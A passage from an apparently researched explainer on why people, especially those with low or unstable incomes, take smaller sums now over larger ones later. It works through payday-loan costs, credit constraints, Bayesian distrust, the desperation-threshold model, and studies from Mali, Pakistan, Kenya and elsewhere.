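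Suppose a child thinks there is an 80% chance that the researcher has gone next door and will return at some point in the next five minutes, and a 20% chance that something will hold her up for half an hour. At the start, the expected wait is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 30, or 8 minutes. After four minutes without her, the quick errand looks less likely and the expected remaining wait is nearly 15 minutes. After five minutes, only the long delay is possible, and 25 minutes remain. A child who was willing to wait 8 minutes for a marshmallow may sensibly refuse to wait another 25.

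Here, each minute that passes without the reward is bad news, whereas in Sozou's model of unknown hazards, a year without a disaster was good news.

In an earlier experiment, McGuire and Kable let adults wait for tokens to gain value or abandon them and start on new ones. Some participants faced waits with a firm upper limit, so that the longer they had waited, the sooner they could expect the reward. Others faced waits that were usually short but occasionally very long. The first group learned to hold on and the second to give up sooner, which was the right response to the waits each faced.

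The argument applies to an adult who turns down a $500 settlement because her lawyer expects $650 "fairly soon". If eight months go by without news, she can reasonably decide to take the $500. She has abandoned her plan, but she isn't present-biased, because she now has reason to expect a longer wait than she did at first. She wouldn't have that reason if she had known from the start that the money would take a year.

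It also can't explain why some people give up almost at once. In the study by Watts and colleagues, 23% of the children whose mothers hadn't completed college waited less than 20 seconds, which is too short for them to learn much from the interviewer's absence. They may have doubted her from the start or wanted the treat too badly to resist.

### Inflation, inequality and community trust

Researchers can't make a country's banks unreliable at random, so the evidence about adults is less direct. In the 61-country survey by Ruggeri and colleagues, participants first chose between about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more in twelve months. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the immediate money saw larger later sums, and those who chose to wait saw smaller ones. It doesn't take much doubt or inflation to justify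 taking the $500:

| Later sum offered instead of $500 now | Take the $500 if the chance of payment is below | Or if yearly inflation is above |
|---|---|---|
| $505 | 99% | 1% |
| $550 | 91% | 10% |
| $600 | 83% | 20% |
| $750 | 67% | 50% |

(Each threshold assumes that the other problem is absent, and the last column also assumes that the person can spend the money at once or protect it from inflation.)

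Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person's choices from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient). People discounted more steeply in worse financial environments and in countries with higher inflation and greater inequality. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, although the detailed results list income among the factors linked to people's choices. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that a harsh financial environment makes people favour the present even if they earn relatively well there.

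This fits the idea that people respond to how reliable money and institutions are. So does Sunde, Falk and Hermle's finding that people who rate their country's institutions more highly are slightly more patient. But high inflation tends to come with other troubles, and the survey didn't measure how likely people thought they were to be paid. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had to make their own assumptions about whether the money would come, and those may reflect what they are used to.

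Trust can also make waiting easier without making the later payment more certain. In *Community Trust Reduces Myopic Decisions of Low-Income Individuals*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2017) start from the premise that people wait only if they believe the later reward will come and financial need doesn't force them to take the smaller, earlier one. In survey data and laboratory studies, low-income people who trusted their communities more made more patient choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues attribute this to people expecting their neighbours to help if money runs short.

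They also studied a two-year programme to build community trust in rural Bangladesh, which involved 121 union councils, the smallest units of rural local government. By the end, residents of the councils in the programme trusted their communities more and chose more patiently than residents of the other councils. A programme of that size may change more than trust, but this is still stronger evidence than a correlation between countries. It also suggests the user's neighbours can matter as much as her payer. If her sister would lend her the rent, she can afford to wait for the $650.

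### A reliable bank and a late employer

Distrust is harder to judge when someone learned it from one set of people and applies it to another. Suppose a reliable bank is to pay the $650, but when the user was a child, the people around her kept only five of the 20 promises she saw them make. She judges any new promise by the share kept so far in her life, so she gives the bank a 25% chance of paying and takes the $500. If the bank then pays her on time every month, the share will take 45 payments, or nearly four years, to reach 77%.

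If she kept a separate tally for the bank, starting from one imaginary kept promise and one broken one, three payments would be enough. So her mistake lies in treating her relatives' behaviour as evidence about a bank. It is also a mistake that she may never discover, because as long as she takes the money now, she doesn't find out whether the bank would have paid later. Telling her about deposit insurance, or suggesting that she leave a small sum there for a month, would do more good than praising patience. (She may also know something that the bank's general reputation leaves out, such as how it has treated her friends.)

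Now suppose the $650 is a bonus from an employer who has paid her late twice. If she can manage without the money, lateness alone is a weak reason to take the $500. Even if the bonus comes three months late, she still earns 30% in fifteen months, or about 23% a year. But an employer who pays late may be running out of cash.

How worried she should be depends on how often the employer has paid on time. Suppose one employer in ten is in serious trouble, and troubled employers pay late half the time, while sound ones pay late 5% of the time. If she has worked there for two months and both payments were late, Bayes' rule gives a 92% chance that the employer is in trouble. If half of troubled employers never pay the bonus and all sound ones pay it, her chance of getting it is about 54%, and she should take the $500.

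If she has worked there for a year and the other ten payments came on time, the chance of serious trouble is only about 2%, and she should wait. But this calculation assumes an employer is either sound or in trouble for the whole year. If the two late payments were the most recent, the ten good months before them are much less reassuring, because the employer may have run into trouble since.

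## Unstable income and lack of credit

Even if the $650 is certain to arrive and prices stay flat, the user still has to get through the year without the $500. Savings or a cheap loan would make that easy. If she has neither, doing so can cost her far more than the $150 she gains by waiting.

### The cost of getting through the gap

Suppose she already owes $500 to a payday lender, a company that makes small loans due in full on the borrower's next payday. According to *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, these lenders charge $10 to $30 per $100 borrowed, and $15 is common. At $15, her loan costs $75 every two weeks, or about 390% a year. Some states allow a rollover if she can't repay on time. The CFPB's *What is a payday loan?* explains that in a rollover, the borrower pays only the fee and the lender moves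 the due date.

If she takes the $500 now, she can clear the debt. If she waits for the $650, two rollovers cost her $150, which is all she would gain by waiting. A full year of rollovers would take 26 fees, or $1,950. If she expected to carry the loan that long, she should refuse any payment below $2,450 a year from now. Her implied annual interest rate would be 390%, due only to the cost of her debt.

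The same offer looks very different to people with other ways of finding $500:

| How she covers $500 while she waits | Cost | What remains of the $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that earn nothing | $0 | $150 |
| Credit card at 12%, for a year | $60 | $90 |
| Credit card at 30%, for a year | $150 | Nothing |
| Payday loan, for two weeks | $75 | $75 |
| Payday loan, for four weeks | $150 | Nothing |
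| Payday loan, for a year | $1,950 | A loss of $1,800 |

(The card rates are roughly the lowest and highest that the CFPB gives, and the sums assume that she pays the interest as it falls due.)

A *credit constraint* means being unable to borrow, or able to borrow only at very high cost. Its importance depends on how much money she is short and for how long. If she needs only $200, each payday loan fee is $30, and she could keep paying it for eight weeks and still gain by waiting. If she is sure of having the money on her next payday, she should borrow once and wait. Payday borrowers may or may not judge correctly how long they will be short.

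*Income volatility*, meaning large, hard-to-predict swings in income or in unavoidable expenses, can give her good reason to take the $500 even if she owes nothing and means to leave it in the bank. Suppose she has no savings and faces a 10% chance each month of a $500 repair bill. To pay it, she would take out a payday loan that would take eight weeks to repay and cost $300 in fees. The chance of at least one such bill during the year is 72%, so keeping $500 in reserve saves her about $215 on average. That is more than the $150 she would gain by waiting, so she should take the money now. At a 5% monthly chance, the reserve saves her only about $138, and she should wait. Someone who looked at her bank balance in a month without a bill might think she had given up the $150 for nothing.

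### What her choice measures

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that a choice like hers to take the $500 measures the marginal utility of money now, divided by its discounted marginal utility later. Marginal utility is the satisfaction from one more dollar, which is high when money is short. They argue that such choices generally don't reveal a fixed trait, so an assistant could be wrong to conclude from hers that she is an impatient person.

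Suppose the user cares about every week equally, can neither save nor borrow, and has a marginal utility of 1 divided by the week's spending. A client has paid her late, so she has $300 to spend this week and expects $600 in every later week. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her now as it will be next week, so she wants at least $2 next week in return for $1 today. But when choosing between $1 in one week and slightly more in two, she waits. Her answers show the same preference reversal as a present-biased person's, even though she has no time preference.

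Real impatience can also fail to show up when a researcher offers people a choice between money now and money later. In an example of Dean and Sautmann's, two people each earn 3 units of income in each of two periods and can save or borrow freely at zero interest. One cares equally about both periods and spends 3 in each. The other gives the second period half the weight of the first and spends 4, then 2. Each has adjusted their spending until an extra unit now is worth the same to them as an extra unit later, so they give the researcher identical answers.

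Most people can borrow a little, but each further loan costs them more. Dean and Sautmann's model predicts that these people will be more patient after a windfall or when they have more savings, and less patient after an unexpected bill. Someone who can borrow freely at a single interest rate, or who ignores her other finances when choosing between money sooner and money later, should show none of these changes.

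To test the model, Dean and Sautmann followed 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, for three weeks in 2012. Each week, the head of the household chose between various sums immediately, from 50 to 400 CFA francs, and 300 francs (about $0.60) a week later. Surveyors visited every week to pay what they owed, which gave participants some reason to trust them.

Participants' choices changed with their households' circumstances. The average participant wanted about 4.7 times as much money to wait a week. When a household received $100 more than usual from sources largely outside its control, such as formal transfers or the repayment of a loan it had made, that multiple fell by about 0.41. An adverse event, such as an illness or a theft, raised it by about 0.28. The multiple also fell when households put more aside, which suggests that they had some ability to save or borrow. Participants were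 more impatient when their households spent more on food and necessities, probably because families were meeting needs they couldn't postpone. Earnings from work had no clear effect, perhaps because people work more when they need money.

These effects are modest. A hundred dollars is more than three weeks' income for the median household, and it changed the required return by less than a tenth. Financial shocks help explain why one household answers differently from week to week, but not why people wanted nearly five times as much money to wait seven days. Dean and Sautmann suggest that borrowing even a small sum may be a nuisance, and that participants may have doubted they would be paid. The 238 people who took the earlier money every time may have been unable to borrow, or may not have engaged with the question. Without the participants who gave the same answer throughout, the median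 required return falls to 1.75 times.

Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself in other weeks, so lasting differences in character can't explain the results. But they had no control over who had a bad week, and impatient people may have more bad weeks because they save less. Cassidy (2018), in *Are the poor so present-biased?*, avoided this problem by varying people's cash at random. She gave 525 women in rural Pakistan, all clients of a small-loans organisation, a fee of 1,000 rupees (about $10, or a day's income for an average household). Some received it at the first session, and others got a receipt to exchange for it two weeks later.

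The women who had to wait for the fee were 31% more likely to look present-biased, meaning that they demanded a higher return for waiting two weeks from today than for waiting two weeks from a later date. The women who waited were chosen at random, so the delay must have caused the difference. Cassidy also measured trust and performance on thinking tasks, and neither seemed to explain it.

Her second comparison, though, shows that a shortage of cash doesn't always make people want money sooner. She interviewed women in some villages before the wheat harvest, when money was tight, and in others after it had begun. The women interviewed before the harvest should have looked more present-biased, but the main difference was that more of them were unusually patient about the near future. Cassidy suggests that they wanted a reserve in case the harvest was poor, or preferred to receive money when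 they could more easily hide it from their husbands.

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the study that included choices about time, the typical person in the before-payday group had 22% less cash and 31% less in the bank than the typical person in the after-payday group. Participants divided $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one that included interest. When the earlier cheque would be sent that day instead of in four weeks, the before-payday group shifted $10.60 more toward it than the after-payday group did.

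Participants also chose between a shorter survey soon and a 30-minute survey a month later. Both groups put the work off more readily when the first deadline was five days away than when it was 90 days away, a sign of present bias. But being close to payday made no difference to these choices. If running out of money weakened self-control, it should have affected the choices about work too. A shortage of cash by itself gives people a reason to change only their choices about money. Carvalho and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in tests of attention, memory and reasoning, which counts against the popular idea that money worries impair thinking.

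The payday result has weaknesses as evidence about credit. The extra $10.60 is about 2% of the money participants were dividing. The shift was clear among people without a credit card and about half as large among those with one. The credit explanation predicts this difference, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The cheques also went by post, and the typical member of the before-payday group finished the survey a day and a half before payday, so a cheque sent that day would probably have arrived after the shortage was over.

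Cassidy's alternative reading is that people who really are present-biased may run out of money before payday, and their bias may show in choices about money only then, because after payday they have enough cash to change when they spend. We also can't learn much about years of poverty from a shortage that everyone knows will end on payday, and Carvalho and colleagues leave the question of long-term poverty open.

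### Low income or unstable income?

A person with a small but steady income may be able to plan years ahead, while someone who earns more but can't predict next month's bills may not. Several studies try to separate the effect of having little from the effect of losing money unexpectedly.

Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, did so in a laboratory in Zurich with 148 men, mostly in their early twenties. Half began with 1,000 points and half with 100, and all of them earned more by counting zeros in tables. After about 35 minutes, half of the rich group lost about 919 points without explanation, and half of the poor group gained the same amount. The men who had just lost money then had the same average income as those who had always been poor, so any difference between the two groups would come from the loss.

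The men then chose between 30 Swiss francs in six or twelve months and a smaller sum the next day. On average, those who had always been poor valued the later payment at 19.43 francs, and those who had just lost money valued it at 16.43. In the beta-delta model, β was 0.89 for the first group and 0.75 for the second, with no clear difference in δ. Men who were poor throughout did not differ significantly from men who were rich throughout.

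The loss was worth about 13 francs, too little to make anyone need the earlier money for expenses such as rent. Haushofer and Fehr found no sign that the men were trying to win back what they had lost, or that stress explained the result. They suggest that a sudden loss may make the world seem riskier. If so, a user who has just lost income may be more impatient than her remaining savings justify. But the evidence is fragile. Differences this large would arise by chance nearly 5% of the time, and the effect of a loss on β wasn't significantly different from the effect of a gain. The earliest payment was also a day away, so the experiment didn't test choices about immediate money.

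Mitra and colleagues, whose crop-planting game came up earlier, offer a reason why unpredictable losses should shorten people's plans. In their computer simulation, an agent starts a plan with a fixed budget. At each step, either a shock drains some of the budget or the eventual reward grows. If the budget runs out before the plan is complete, the agent gets nothing. Mitra and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times for each setting and looked for the length of plan with the highest average reward:

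| Chance of a shock at each step | Best plan with a low budget | Best plan with a high budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 30% | About 270 steps | About 570 steps |

When each step has a 5% chance of a shock, a plan of 1,000 steps meets about 50 shocks. Even the low budget can usually absorb them, so a low budget on its own doesn't shorten the best plan. At 30%, the agent meets about 80 shocks in the first 270 steps, and a longer plan risks using up the budget before it yields anything. The exact numbers mean little outside the simulation, because 1,000 steps was the longest plan available and a step doesn't stand for a day or a week. The result also depends on a harsh rule that a failed plan yields nothing and the agent can't borrow to save it, whereas a real person often keeps something or can borrow.

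In the game, participants filled a field of 40 slots with three crops. Apples and rice grew quickly, and apples paid more than rice but were riskier. Teak took six rounds to grow and paid the most at harvest. Participants' budgets were always tight. Their expenses almost never exceeded their budgets in calm periods, but did about a third of the time in turbulent periods. Mitra and colleagues calculated that planting only teak was best when shocks were rare, stopped being best when shocks struck in 30% of rounds, and lost money when they struck in 80%.

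In the first experiment, 69 participants experienced about ten shocks each. Mitra and colleagues compared the number of teak plants in the field in the six rounds before and after each shock. Teak fell by an average of 0.34 plants, a tiny change, and apples rose by about as much. Participants seemed to return to teak in calmer periods, though the evidence is weak.

The second experiment removed the turbulent periods but kept the tight budget. Its 19 participants planted more teak as the game went on, so having little money didn't stop them from learning that the slow crop paid best.

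The third experiment tested whether shocks affect people differently when they are predictable. Every participant faced 16 shocks. For 28 participants, the shocks came at random. The other 30 knew in advance that a turbulent period was coming, and its shocks followed a regular pattern. The number of teak plants fell by an average of 1.6 after random shocks but did not change significantly after predictable ones. After random shocks, participants also planted more rice, the safe, quick crop.

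Mitra and colleagues conclude that unpredictability drives the shift toward short-term plans. This is plausible, because someone who knows when a bill will come can set money aside for it. But their measure compares the rounds before and after each shock, so it would show almost no change if participants who knew that turbulence was coming had cut back on teak before the first shock and kept it low. All three experiments also used a tight budget, so they can't show how much a bigger one would help. Mitra and colleagues expect cash transfers and free healthcare, which reduce the impact of unexpected expenses, to do more than debt relief or small loans to help people plan further ahead, but they didn't test this.

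Growing up poor is also linked to steeper discounting, but only weakly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (Felton, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 studies of family income and discounting among people under 18. It found a pooled correlation of −0.10 (margin of error −0.12 to −0.08), which means that family income accounts for about 1% of the variation in discounting. Even this may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that studies with weak findings may have gone unpublished.

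Some measures of instability at home had stronger links with discounting. Correlations with harsh parenting and household chaos were around 0.25 in some of the studies, although chaos had no significant link with discounting a year earlier in the same sample. Each of these figures comes from only one or two samples, so it is too early to say that instability matters more than income. Felton and colleagues also note that the studies don't account for genes, which could make both parents and children impatient and their households unstable. Most children don't pay rent or have debts of their own, so if poverty makes them discount more steeply, it probably does so by shaping their habits and expectations.

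### People who consider the offer in isolation

Many people don't consider their wider finances when a researcher offers them money, although all of this assumes that they do. The habit of making each decision in isolation is called *narrow bracketing*. Someone who does this might take $500 rather than wait for $650 even though she has thousands of dollars in savings, or wait for the $650 even though a payday loan is costing her $75 every two weeks.

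In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) made it as easy as they could for people to take their other money into account. They recruited students at the University of California, San Diego, with accounts at the same bank, and made every payment by electronic transfer. Some of the 118 students in the analysis chose when to receive up to $21, and others chose when to pay it. The researchers set opening and closing payments so that all the students could end up with the same total. A student thinking about her whole bank balance should have treated the two tasks alike.

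The students did not behave this way. Those who were making payments chose to pay early, which left them with about 16 percentage points less of the available money at the first date. At zero interest, students who were receiving money often left some of it until later, though they could have taken it all and put it in the bank. Having to hand over $22 at the start had no detectable effect on their choices. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that only a modest fraction of people weigh such offers against what they could earn or borrow elsewhere, and that researchers can therefore use choices about money to measure discounting.

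This finding conflicts less with the Malian and Pakistani results than it seems to. A student with a bank account probably won't miss $22 for a few weeks, so she has little reason to think about the rest of her finances, while a woman who has just learned that she must wait two weeks for a day's income has more. Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024), in *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, found both kinds of behaviour in one experiment in Kenya. Large, randomly assigned cash transfers made people choose more patiently, so they weren't ignoring their finances. But they passed up chances to profit from differences between the researchers' offers and an equivalent savings product, which someone who considered everything together would have taken.

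Narrow bracketing affects what an observer can infer from the user's choice, but it doesn't change which choice is better for her. If she owes $500 to a payday lender and will have to keep rolling the loan over, she should take the $500 whether or not she was thinking about the loan when she answered.

Lack of a good way to save can also make people prefer to wait. In Mali, between 7% and 10% of participants each week chose 300 francs a week later over 350 francs immediately. They were in effect paying the surveyors to hold their money, which makes sense for someone who would otherwise lose it to theft or to relatives' requests. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2025), in *Structuring cash transfers*, asked low-income households in Kenya how they would like to receive aid. Most preferred a few large payments to many small ones, and some asked to receive the money later. Households that received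 the money later in the year had higher incomes a year and a half afterwards. But households' willingness to wait was sensitive to small changes in their cash flow around the time they decided.

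## Why an urgent need can outweigh a larger sum later

People who are short of money often defend taking the smaller sum by saying that they need it now. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) gives an example from the television series *Atlanta*. A pawn shop offers Earn, who is broke, $90 for his phone. A friend talks him into a chain of trades instead, and he ends up with a stake in breeding dogs that should pay $800 in eight months. When Earn hears how long that will take, he protests, "I need to eat today, not in September."

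Du Buisson de Courson (2026) objects in *The desperation threshold* that Earn will also need to eat in September. Whether he should wait depends on how much he needs money on both dates, and someone who is poor today will probably still be poor in eight months.

The user whose client paid her late wanted $2 next week for $1 today because she expected to have twice as much to spend by then. If she had $300 to spend every week, a dollar would be worth the same to her in both weeks, and she would have no reason to ask for more than $1. If she had $300 this week but expected only $150 next week, she should give up $1 today for anything over 50 cents next week.

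Epper (2017), in *Income Expectations, Limited Liquidity, and Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, shows that if people can't borrow cheaply and expect their income to rise soon, ordinary exponential discounting is enough to produce very high implied interest rates that fall as the delay grows. If they expect their income to drop, the rates rise with the delay. This is a good explanation of impatience caused by a temporary shortage, as in someone a week from payday, but not of impatience in someone who has been poor for years and expects to stay poor.

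### What early money can build

Mell and colleagues point out that money received now can be useful throughout the delay. They count as capital anything that makes a person more productive or safer, including her body, her home, her tools and her skills. If she waits for a larger reward, she gives up whatever the extra capital would have brought her in the meantime, even if the reward is certain to arrive. Earn will need to eat in September, but a bicycle he buys today might bring in the money for food.

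Waiting costs the most for people with the least capital, provided that each addition to their capital earns less than the one before. Suppose that tools worth K dollars bring in 20√K dollars a year and keep their value. Someone with $400 of tools earns $400 a year from them. If she takes $500 now and spends it on more tools, she earns $600 a year. After one year she has $500 of extra tools and $200 of extra income, which is more than the $650 she would get by waiting. For someone who starts with $10,000 of tools, another $500 of tools adds only about $49 a year, so she should wait. Their best choices differ even though both are certain to be paid and neither has any time preference.

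Mell and colleagues derive this from a model of natural selection, in which an organism first puts everything it gains into growth and later puts everything into reproduction. If its risk of death is constant, the discount rate that selection favours during growth is

r = p′(K)

where p(K) is what capital K produces per unit of time and p′(K) is how much one more unit of capital would add. The risk of death doesn't appear in the formula, although in Yaari's it adds to the discount rate. An organism that isn't yet reproducing gets nothing from its resources if it dies, whether it collected them early or late. It stops growing when p′(K) has fallen to its death rate, and from then on the death rate alone sets its discounting. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that people don't live in two separate phases like this, since adults go on learning skills and buying houses.

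The argument also requires that more capital can improve the person's situation. Where there are no customers, roads or jobs, extra tools earn little, so people lose little by waiting, and the model predicts patience. Mell and colleagues conclude that deprivation usually means starting with very little, rather than living where nothing one does makes much difference. But they base this conclusion partly on the fact that poor people discount the future steeply, so they can't also use that fact to test the model.

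A better test would compare Mell and colleagues' account with Pepper and Nettle's, in which people become impatient because they have little control over what happens to them. In Mell and colleagues' model, people are most impatient when their own actions make the most difference. Their model also implies that people discount the future steeply in very unequal cities, where some households have almost nothing but could still get ahead, and are more patient in countries with generous welfare states. Mell and colleagues mention data in which people in faster-growing economies discounted more, but say that these predictions need much more evidence.

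### A sharp line between enough and not enough

Du Buisson de Courson wanted a reason for impatience that applies even to people who don't expect their lives to improve. The *desperation threshold* is the level of resources that just covers basic needs. A loss that pushes someone below it is much worse than a loss of the same size that doesn't.

In the model, a person lives through two periods. A random shock moves her resources up or down before the first period, and another does so before the second. In the simplest of four versions, each dollar is worth one unit of satisfaction, and she loses a further w units in every period she spends below the line. Let x be how far above the line she starts, σ (sigma) the standard deviation of each shock, and d the change she expects between the two periods. In return for $1 in the first period, she wants R dollars in the second:

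R = [1 + (w/σ) φ(x/σ)] / [1 + (w/(σ√2)) φ((x + d)/(σ√2))]

Here φ (phi) is the height of the standard bell curve. The 1s stand for the ordinary value of a dollar, and the other terms stand for the chance that this dollar is the one that lifts her over the line. By the second period she has been through two shocks, so the bell curve is √2 times as wide and lower in the middle.

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of $200, falling below the line feels as bad as losing $2,000, and she expects no change:

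| Where she starts | What she wants in the second period for $1 in the first |
|---|---|
| On the line | $1.31 |
| $200 above | $1.07 |
| $235 above | $1.00 |
| $400 above | $0.76 |
| $1,000 above | $0.99 |

When she is on the line, she knows that a dollar is likely to matter now. Later, she may be so far above or below the line that a dollar won't make a difference. She therefore discounts the future, even though she doesn't expect to be any better off. The same is true whenever she is within σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18 standard deviations, of the line on either side.

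A little further up, she is almost sure to meet her needs now but less sure about later, so she is unusually patient. (The model assumes that money from the first period is gone by the second. In real life she could save the dollar instead of accepting 76 cents later.) Far above the line, she treats the two periods alike.

Uncertainty alone has only a modest effect, because R never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, however bad it is to fall below the line. The formula also applies only to small sums. With the numbers above, $500 in the first period would cut her chance of being below the line in that period from 50% to about 1%, and $650 in the second period would do almost exactly the same for that period. So she should wait for the $650 even if she starts on the line.

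The effect is much stronger when she knows her present position. The √2 comes from comparing two future dates, one with twice the variance of the other. If she knows that she is a few dollars short today but has no idea what her position will be next year, R has no upper limit.

An urgent need can also produce answers that look like present bias. If financial shocks accumulate at random, their typical total grows with the square root of the delay. For someone on the line between meeting the need and falling short, who cares about little else, a dollar in four weeks is worth half as much as a dollar in one week, but a dollar in 52 weeks is worth 97% as much as a dollar in 49. She would demand a large premium for the first three-week wait and hardly any for the second. If she changes her mind in week 49, she may have a good reason, because by then she knows how close to the line she is.

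### Whether she can recover

Du Buisson de Courson's other three versions differ in what happens to someone who falls below the line. In "hibernation", she gets nothing from that period but can still recover in the next. In "game over", falling short in the first period also leaves her with nothing from the second. In "all in vain", falling short in either period leaves her with nothing from both, as when a child starves and everything that went into raising it is lost.

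All four versions predict impatience close to the line and extra patience a little above it, but their predictions differ for people far below it. In the simplest version, someone far below the line treats the two periods alike, because no realistic sum would get her over it in either. In the hibernation version, she becomes extremely patient, because money can't help her this month and she should save whatever she can for a month when it might.

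In the "game over" case, she becomes extremely impatient. If she has only a 10% chance of keeping her home this month, a dollar next month has at most a 10% chance of doing her any good. This resembles collection risk, but the danger depends on how much money she has now, so the earlier payment may remove it. Du Buisson de Courson uses eviction to illustrate "game over", but suggests that it may lie between "game over" and "hibernation". An evicted tenant can rent again, though she may first have to find a deposit.

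Expectations have a U-shaped effect on impatience. Suppose the woman in the table starts on the line and expects to be $400 better off in the second period. She wants $2.45 later to give up $1 now, instead of $1.31, because she probably won't need the money by then. If she expects to be $400 worse off, she also wants $2.45, because by then a dollar probably won't be enough to save her. She is most patient when she expects to be on the line in the second period.

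Epper's model predicts impatience only for people with rising incomes, so the new part of the U-shaped pattern is the impatience among pessimists. That part is missing from the all-in-vain version, in which there is no point in enjoying the first period if the second will ruin it.

### Three users with the same offer

Suppose first that a user will lose her home tomorrow unless she pays $500 of back rent. Under both models, she should take $500 now over $650 in a year, because her home is capital she would otherwise have to do without for that year, and she knows exactly how much she needs to keep it. If eviction would cost her $3,000, she should take the $500 over any payment below $3,500 in a year. But if she owes $2,000 and can't raise the rest, the $500 won't save her home. The $650 might then be more useful, as part of a deposit on her next home, unless losing this one would also take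 away the job or the health she needs to start again.

A user may be poor but have income and bills that hardly vary. If she is $50 above the line and her typical shock is $20, she is two and a half standard deviations above it, so the threshold model predicts patience. With the same average income but shocks of $200, she would be well inside the impatient band. Mell and colleagues' model does not depend on how steady her income is. Under that model, she should take the $500 if it would pay for something that earns her more than $150 over the year, such as a driving licence that gets her a better job, and otherwise wait.

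If a user has no hope of meeting a need, the case for waiting depends on whether money now could still help for a while. If she owes $20,000 and neither payment would make any difference, she has no reason to hurry under Mell and colleagues' model or the simplest version of the threshold model, so she may as well wait for the extra $150. If she can still keep her home this year but is sure to lose it next year, most versions of the threshold model favour taking the money now, while it can do some good.

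*Endogenous Time and Behavioral Poverty Trap* gives a less flattering explanation of the hopeless user's impatience: a person with a bleak future avoids thinking about it because doing so is distressing, and she ends up poorer as a result. In a randomised trial in Mozambique, farming households planned further ahead after receiving subsidised supplies and a matched savings programme. This result fits both this explanation and the threshold model, because the programme improved the households' means as well as their prospects. It therefore doesn't show whether the hopeless user's impatience is a mistake, which is where the two explanations differ.

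### What researchers have tested

The best evidence concerns the timing of needs. *Scarcity and Intertemporal Choice* (Sharma, Tully and Wang, 2022) reports an experiment with engaged Americans who were recruited through Facebook in April 2019 and entered in a lottery for either $200 now or $300 on 1 July. Half first described what they wanted at their wedding but couldn't afford, and the others described what they were looking forward to. The analysis covered 752 people who were paying for most of the wedding themselves.

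Thinking about what they couldn't afford raised the share choosing the $200 from 49.5% to 63.0% among people marrying before 1 July, but lowered it from 19.5% to 11.1% among those marrying later. If feeling short of money simply made people short-sighted, both groups should have become more impatient. However, the increase in the first group is only just statistically significant, and a wedding is not a basic need.

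In another of their experiments, some participants imagined a five-day hike on which a bear had eaten half their food. They were much less likely to eat a protein bar straight away than those whose food was safe (26% against 69%), and more likely to eat wild berries that might give them a headache later (23% against 6%). Both choices would make their food last longer. The bear had no effect on a choice unrelated to food.

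A small immediate payment can also reduce impatience. Festjens and Goukens (2023) summarise their research in which people chose between, for example, $100 now and $200 later. In the usual version, people under financial pressure chose less patiently than others. When everyone also received an immediate payment regardless of their choice, this difference virtually disappeared. That result is consistent with a little money covering today's need so that the rest can wait. But the payment had the same effect when the researchers only made people feel financially strained, so an actual shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation.

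These experiments support the idea that people want money when they need it, which Epper, as well as Mell and colleagues, could also accept. They don't test features specific to the threshold model, such as the width of the impatient band. A basic need also can't explain why the men in Haushofer and Fehr's laboratory became more impatient after losing a sum too small to threaten their rent.

There is some evidence for the pessimistic half of the U, in which people with poor prospects save less. *A Glass Half Full of Money* (Gladstone and Pomerance, 2025) found in data on 143,461 people that optimists saved more, especially among those with low incomes. This doesn't fit the other half well, in which people with bright prospects should also save less. But general optimism isn't the same as expecting a higher income, and people may save little for reasons other than steep discounting.

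The threshold model also predicts that people just above the threshold are more patient than the rich. Du Buisson de Courson knows of no survey that shows this, and cites one study in which patience rose with wealth across the whole range.

The thesis's only data analysis concerns risk taking, not waiting, and uses data Daniel Nettle had collected to study how poverty affects mental health. Both extreme caution and extreme risk taking were more common among people on low incomes, as the threshold model predicts. Du Buisson de Courson nevertheless calls it a "toy model" and worries about applying it too widely. A colleague, Arnaud Wolff, interviewed people in poverty and found that most managed to make ends meet, usually by budgeting or asking people they knew for help. If a user can do the same, being $50 short may mean having to make an awkward request for help rather than being evicted.

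## When impatience is a mistake

A user who is healthy, trusts the payer, and has savings and no urgent bills may still take $500 now over $650 in a year. Illness, distrust and need can't explain that choice. If she later wishes she had waited, she may be present-biased, or she may have misjudged how much a year's delay should matter. She may have been too absorbed in this week's spending to think about next year, or believed something false about the payer or the cost of a loan.

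The best reason to call much impatience a mistake is that people themselves consider it one. They make plans, break them, and sometimes pay for help keeping them.

### Work that people put off

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) looked for present bias in choices about work rather than money, because people needn't spend a payment on the day it arrives. Participants divided dull tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They did this once well in advance and again when the first date arrived. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had planned. That corresponds to a β of about 0.9, compared with about 0.97 in a companion study of choices about money.

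Some participants may have had a good reason to cut back, such as a bad night or an exam. But surprises should make the day easier about as often as they make it harder, so they can't explain why people did less than planned on average. Habitual optimism could explain it. Someone who always expects to have more free time next month than she ends up with will fall behind because of a false belief, even if she has no present bias.

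But an optimist of that kind would see no reason to commit herself in advance, and many participants wanted to. Augenblick and colleagues offered them a rule that made their earlier plan more likely to count. When the rule was free, 59% chose it, and people whose choices about work showed more present bias were more likely to want it. Few would pay even a small amount for it.

Present bias may be stronger than this experiment suggests. Researchers often ask participants to make many choices and then carry out one at random, so no single choice is certain to take effect. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared what they chose two days ahead with what they chose when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain.

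Even so, a β of 0.9 wouldn't make the user take the $500. With δ at 0.95, the $650 would still be worth about $556 to her, so she would wait. Present bias changes her choice only if her β is below about 0.81.

### People who foresee their own bias

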